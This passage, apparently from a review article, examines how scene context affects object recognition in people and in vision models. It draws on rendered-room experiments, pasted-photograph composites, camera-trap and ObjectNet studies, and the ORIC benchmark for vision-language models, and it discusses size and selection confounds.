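The researchers tested people on the same pictures. A red box marked the object's position for one second, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed a name. Each experiment had 400 participants, with about 67,000 trials in all. To avoid memory effects, each person saw only one object from each category.

People named 71% of the objects correctly across all conditions, including 66% of those smaller than two degrees of visual angle and 76% of the larger ones. Accuracy in normal scenes was higher than the average of the other conditions by 19.5 percentage points for small objects and 10.7 for large ones. Those averages include the grey backgrounds and the double violations, so the differences don't show how much any single violation reduced accuracy.

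People did best in normal scenes. When an object violated only gravity or only co-occurrence, they still did better than with no scene, perhaps because, as Karev points out, even an odd spot in an apartment suggests a household object. When an object violated both, they did worse than with no scene. This fits the experiments by Biederman and colleagues. The review *Statistics of high-level scene context* reports that several violations together hurt performance in those experiments more than one did.

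The enlarged objects are probably the strongest evidence. People recognised them less accurately as the enlargement increased, even though larger objects show more detail and are usually easier to recognise. The objects had no cut edges and stood in otherwise normal scenes, so the most likely cause is that they were the wrong size for the room. People use size to tell similar things apart, and a ball several times the usual size is more likely to be a beach ball. Part of the fall in accuracy could be because an enlarged object covers more of the room, leaving less of the scene to help people recognise it.

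The scoring may exaggerate all these effects a little. The researchers accepted any name given by a separate group, who had unlimited time but saw only the normal scenes. "Container" counted as correct for a box of Chinese food because someone in that group had used it. A box in an odd place might prompt a different but equally reasonable name, which would count as an error.

### What human observers add

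When people make mistakes on a context violation that involves no pasting, the surroundings must affect recognition itself, at least at a glance, and the errors can't all come from a network's inexperience with cut edges. If only the models failed, it could be because they depend on the scene more than people do, or because something about the pictures that people ignore disrupts them.

Human errors on composites are weaker evidence, because pasting may disrupt people too. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* compares people with VGG-16, an old convolutional network, on the same objects in fitting and unfitting scenes, such as a hatchet in a forest and in a supermarket. The network's accuracy was 27 points lower in the unfitting scenes. People's accuracy had dropped by 13 or 14 points in two earlier experiments. People therefore share some of the network's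 difficulty, but the comparison doesn't show whether the network's larger drop comes from heavier reliance on scenes or from greater sensitivity to how the pictures were made.

Artifacts can also hide a context effect in people. In a pilot experiment for *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, people did equally well whether or not a rendered object suited the photograph behind it. The researchers suspected that the object was easy to separate from its background because the two differed in style, though they thought the objects' size might also have mattered. Rendering the whole scene avoids this difference in style.

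Only the people had a time limit, which matters when comparing them with the models. The human results concern quick recognition, and Karev expects that people with unlimited time would name nearly all the rendered objects.

### Models in the rendered rooms

The researchers trained four models on photographs from COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels, and tested them on the 16 categories that it shares with the rendered pictures. The models differ in how much of the scene they use:

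| Model | What it uses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| CRTNet | Object and whole picture, combined by attention | 0.89 |
| Faster R-CNN | Object's region in features from the whole picture | 0.73 |
| DenseNet | Only the object's bounding box | 0.66 |
| CATNet | Object and whole picture, examined in several steps | 0.36 |

CRTNet, the model Bomatter and colleagues designed, did best in normal scenes and worst when an object violated both gravity and co-occurrence, as people did. It did worse than people in every condition, though it came close on large objects. The correlations cover 12 conditions, six for small objects and six for large ones. People and CRTNet both do better on large objects, which alone would produce some of the 0.89 correlation between them.

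DenseNet's results help to check whether the violations changed how the objects themselves looked. The network receives almost nothing outside the object's box, so if the violations had made objects darker, blurrier or more hidden, its accuracy should have fallen too. Most of the conditions hardly affected it, and it did better on objects that broke the co-occurrence rule than on those in normal scenes. CRTNet's losses on the same objects therefore probably come from the rest of the room. This comparison separates object from scene about as directly as any of the designs, although it depends on one older network and 16 kinds of object.

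### The same models on pasted photographs

The researchers also ran these models on the composites that Zhang and colleagues had used to test people in the group's earlier study. In those composites, COCO objects from 55 categories were moved to the same position in another photograph. That photograph counted as matching if it already contained an object of the same class, and as mismatching otherwise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged with equal weight over four object sizes.

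| | Original | Matched | Mismatched | Compositing drop | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.6 | 51.0 | 31.5 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| CRTNet | 78.3 | 75.1 | 42.3 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| CATNet | 61.3 | 56.5 | 21.7 | 4.8 | 34.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 51.4 | 38.9 | 30.0 | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| DenseNet | 50.1 | 45.4 | 42.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Compositing reduced people's accuracy more than any model's. For the smallest objects, people's accuracy fell from 56.0% on the originals to 18.8% in matching scenes. On average over the four object sizes, about half of their total drop in accuracy occurred even in matching scenes.

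Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons why matching scenes helped people less than the originals did. The pasted object may be the wrong size for its neighbours, pasting leaves unnatural boundaries, and each original photograph has clues of its own. The boundaries seem to have little effect on DenseNet, which lost only 4.7 points on average even though its input includes the whole cut edge, since a pasted object's outline lies inside its bounding box. People may be more sensitive to such edges in a picture they see for a fifth of a second, or most of their loss may come from the other two causes.

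DenseNet's background gap was only 3.0 points. It should have been much larger if pasted edges were much harsher in mismatched scenes. CRTNet, which has a similar feature extractor, had a gap of 32.8 points, so most of its gap must depend on something outside the box. At one object size DenseNet's gap reached 6.9 points, so the effects of the edges and the new background inside the box aren't always negligible.

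Some of CRTNet's gap may not reflect knowledge about scenes. The matching photographs contained another object of the same class, and unless the pasted object covered it, a model could get the right answer by recognising that one. This could explain why CRTNet scored higher in matching scenes (81.4%) than on the originals (78.4%) for objects of the second-smallest size. The other object still counts as context by the definition used here, but a second sheep makes a pasted sheep far easier to identify than a pasture would.

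### Showing the scene before the object

The pasting test was one of ten experiments in which Zhang and colleagues altered 2,259 COCO photographs. Each experiment had 80 participants, and there were 64,000 trials in total. The researchers wanted to know when and how context helps recognition, but several experiments also test individual artifacts.

One artifact is a difference in sharpness between an object and its background. The researchers blurred everything except the object, using blurs of 2 to 32 pixels in pictures 1,280 pixels wide. People did as well with blurs of up to 8 pixels as with the sharp photograph. At 32 pixels, the scene no longer helped them. A moderate mismatch in sharpness therefore doesn't impair people's recognition, as long as they can still make out the scene. For medium-sized objects, blurring the object instead impaired recognition more, even though it changed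 far fewer pixels.

In another experiment, researchers cut each photograph into equal pieces and shuffled all but the piece containing the object, which left straight seams in the surroundings. People were as accurate with four pieces as with the intact photograph, despite the seams. Their accuracy fell with 16 or 64 pieces, when the layout of the scene was much harder to follow. CATNet, a model the researchers designed for this study, got worse only with 64 pieces. The seams never crossed the object, so the experiment doesn't show that a cut edge around the object is harmless.

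The researchers also pasted intact objects onto synthetic textures that kept the colours and fine patterns of the original photographs but nothing recognisable. These textures didn't help people recognise the objects, and accuracy was slightly lower than when only the object's box was visible. A background that matches the right scene only in colours and patterns isn't enough to help recognition, which agrees with what Lauer, Schmidt and Võ found with scrambled materials.

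The best of these experiments for separating artifacts from context showed the object and the scene in separate pictures, so no clash of edges, light or texture between them could have affected the result. People first saw the scene without the object for 25 to 200 milliseconds, and then the object without the scene. Even 25 milliseconds of the scene improved recognition, and for small objects, 100 milliseconds helped as much as seeing both at once.

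This experiment measures only how much the right scene helps. Zhang and colleagues didn't combine the delay with mismatched scenes, so it doesn't show how much a wrong scene harms recognition. Adding that condition would be easy, and people's results on it would be free of pasting artifacts. Most classifiers take a single picture, so researchers would need another way to test them, but a vision-language model could take two pictures in turn.

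### Photographs taken in unusual places

Tests with unedited photographs began well before the current models. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from some locations and tested it on pictures from both those locations and new ones. Its error rate was about 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Pasting can't explain the difference, because the animals were photographed where they stood.

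Cropping the pictures to the animals lowered the error rates to about 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so the wider scene had evidently caused many of the errors. But the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Each camera has its own angle, distance and lighting, and these change how the animal looks as well as what surrounds it.

Barbu and colleagues (2019) tried to control such differences when the pictures for their ObjectNet dataset were taken. They asked people to photograph household objects, specifying the room, the object's position and the camera angle. Recognition models did 40–45% worse than on other benchmarks. Borji (2020) pointed out that many of the photographs contained several objects. Running the models on the labelled object alone, instead of the whole scene, improved performance by about 20–30%. Borji still found a large drop compared with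 ImageNet, but the unusual rotations and viewpoints could account for much of it.

*FOCUS* (2021) describes about 21,000 photographs of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings, labelled with the location, weather and time of day. Popular ImageNet classifiers did worse in the uncommon settings, and further training on the collection reduced the problem. The separate labels let researchers compare the same kind of object in two places under similar weather. But an uncommon setting may also make the object itself harder to see, since a car is darker at night than at noon and snow may cover part of it.

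The general weakness of ordinary photographs is that the object's appearance can change along with the scene. A cow on a beach might be lying down, far from the camera or half hidden by a dune, because cows behave differently on beaches than in pastures and people photograph them differently there. A composite can avoid this problem by using exactly the same cow in both scenes.

### Unexpected and missing objects in ORIC

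*ORIC* applies the idea to recent vision-language models. Li and colleagues used 1,000 COCO photographs to write 2,000 questions of the form "Is there a train in the image?" Half are about objects that are present but unexpected, and half are about objects that are absent but plausible.

To find unexpected objects, the researchers divided the objects in each photograph into a larger and a smaller half. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger ones, without the picture, and asked whether one of the smaller ones was likely to be there. If the answer was no, that object could be used in a question. For the absent objects, they found the most similar photograph in the collection, used CLIP to score how well each absent object's name fitted it, and kept the names with the highest scores.

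The main result is a macro F1 score, which balances two kinds of error. For the answer "yes", precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Qwen3-VL-8B had a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 74.6% for "yes", giving an F1 of about 78.5. Its F1 for "no" was 80.6, so its macro F1, the average of the two, was 79.6. The table compares this macro F1 with the model's score on POPE, an older set of yes-or-no questions about COCO objects that mostly suit their scenes.

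| Model | POPE, macro F1 | ORIC, macro F1 | ORIC, present objects found | ORIC, absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 | 49.2% | 82.4% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.0 | 72.5 | 91.7% | 55.1% |
| OWLv2 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 63.1% | 81.4% |

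The last two are detectors that search for any object given by name. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest ORIC score of the 18 vision-language models. These models are no longer current, but they are newer than most of those in the pasting experiments.

In a smaller test, the researchers kept the pictures from 50 POPE questions but asked about a different object in each, such as a vehicle instead of a bat at a baseball game. Four models had macro F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones. Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, because the pictures were identical. But the new objects may have been harder to see. A bat in the batter's hands is probably easier to see than a vehicle in the background, and with only 25 questions about objects that were present, a few tiny objects would have a large effect.

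The absent objects avoid this problem because they can't be too small or badly lit. GPT-5 correctly classified 96.1% of them as absent when the researchers chose them at random, and 84.5% when they chose plausible ones. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 97.2% to 83.9%, and Grounding DINO from 85.5% to 53.1%. Expectations from the scene are the obvious explanation, but something in the picture may also look like the absent object, as when a model mistakes a cow for a sheep. CLIP's scores could favour such lookalikes as well as objects that merely belong in the scene.

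### How much smaller objects explain

Small objects make up 44.8% of those in ORIC but only 27.6% in POPE, while large ones make up 14.0% and 37.4%. Small objects are harder to find in any scene, so part of the difference between the two benchmarks must come from size. The results for each size make it possible to estimate how much:

| Present objects that GPT-5 found | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
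| POPE | 78.2% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| ORIC | 67.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |

When each row is weighted by its own benchmark's mix of object sizes, GPT-5 finds about 88% of the objects in POPE and 72% in ORIC, a difference of 16 points. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, GPT-5 would find about 85% of its objects, so size explains about 3 of the 16 points. By the same calculation, size explains about 3 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's 14-point difference.

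The remaining 11 to 13 points aren't necessarily a context effect. The size bands are broad, and the "small" objects in ORIC may be smaller on average than those in POPE. The calculation also doesn't account for occlusion, blur or odd angles. An unexpected object often isn't the photographer's subject, so it is more likely to be out of focus or cut off by the frame.

Grounding DINO's results suggest that most of the unexpected objects were at least visible. The detector found 91.7% of them, compared with 95.5% of present objects chosen at random. However, it also reported nearly half of the absent objects, and a detector with so many false positives will report most of the present ones too.

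Comparing people with models on the same questions would help, as it did with the rendered scenes. Li and colleagues had people label 200 of the questions, but they used the labels as an alternative answer key and don't report how often people missed an object. They also checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in 2%. In the 150 questions about objects that were present, they judged 82 of the objects strongly out of keeping with the scene and 65 borderline, so many of the "unexpected" objects are only mildly unusual.

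Closer views like those in *DO-Bench* would be another useful check. If a model still misses the vehicle when it is given only the part of the photograph around it, the vehicle is probably hard to recognise in any scene.

### When selection builds in the result

Choosing photographs because models find them difficult can create an apparent context effect. Suppose a model recognises 80% of objects in both usual and unusual scenes, so the scene makes no difference. A researcher then keeps all the usual photographs but only the unusual ones that a similar model got wrong. The first model will tend to fail on many of the same photographs, perhaps scoring 50%, and the 30-point difference will look like an effect of the scene. COinCO's check has the opposite bias, because Yang and colleagues kept only the inpainted objects that a detector could find.

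ORIC is less exposed to this than a collection of known failures would be. GPT-5 chose the unexpected objects from a list of names without seeing the pictures, so it couldn't pick the blurred ones. It might still have picked objects that its own expectations would later cause it to miss, but the results give little sign of this. Compared with randomly chosen objects, its choices lowered the share of present objects found by 9.6 points for GPT-5, 8.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.1 for InternVL3-9B and 18.5 for Emu3-Chat.

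The mix of questions in a test can also make one kind seem harder than it is. For each of three models, Li and colleagues list 50 questions that the model got wrong under all four wordings they tried. Of each model's 50 failures, 23 to 25 involved expectations from the scene as a whole, and they conclude that such expectations are the greatest challenge. But about half of the questions in their hand-checked sample were of this kind, so the models may have failed on them no more often than on the others. Questions about the missing member of a set, such as a fork beside a knife and spoon, made up about 11% of the sample but 16–22% of the failures, so if anything these were harder, though the numbers are small.

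The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions made in the same way from other photographs. Afterwards, it correctly answered "no" for 89.8% of absent objects, up from 84.7%, but the share of unexpected objects it detected rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. The model may have learned to rely less on the scene when an object is absent, while many of the objects it still missed were hard to see. It also became slightly more likely to answer "no" in general, which would produce part of the same pattern.
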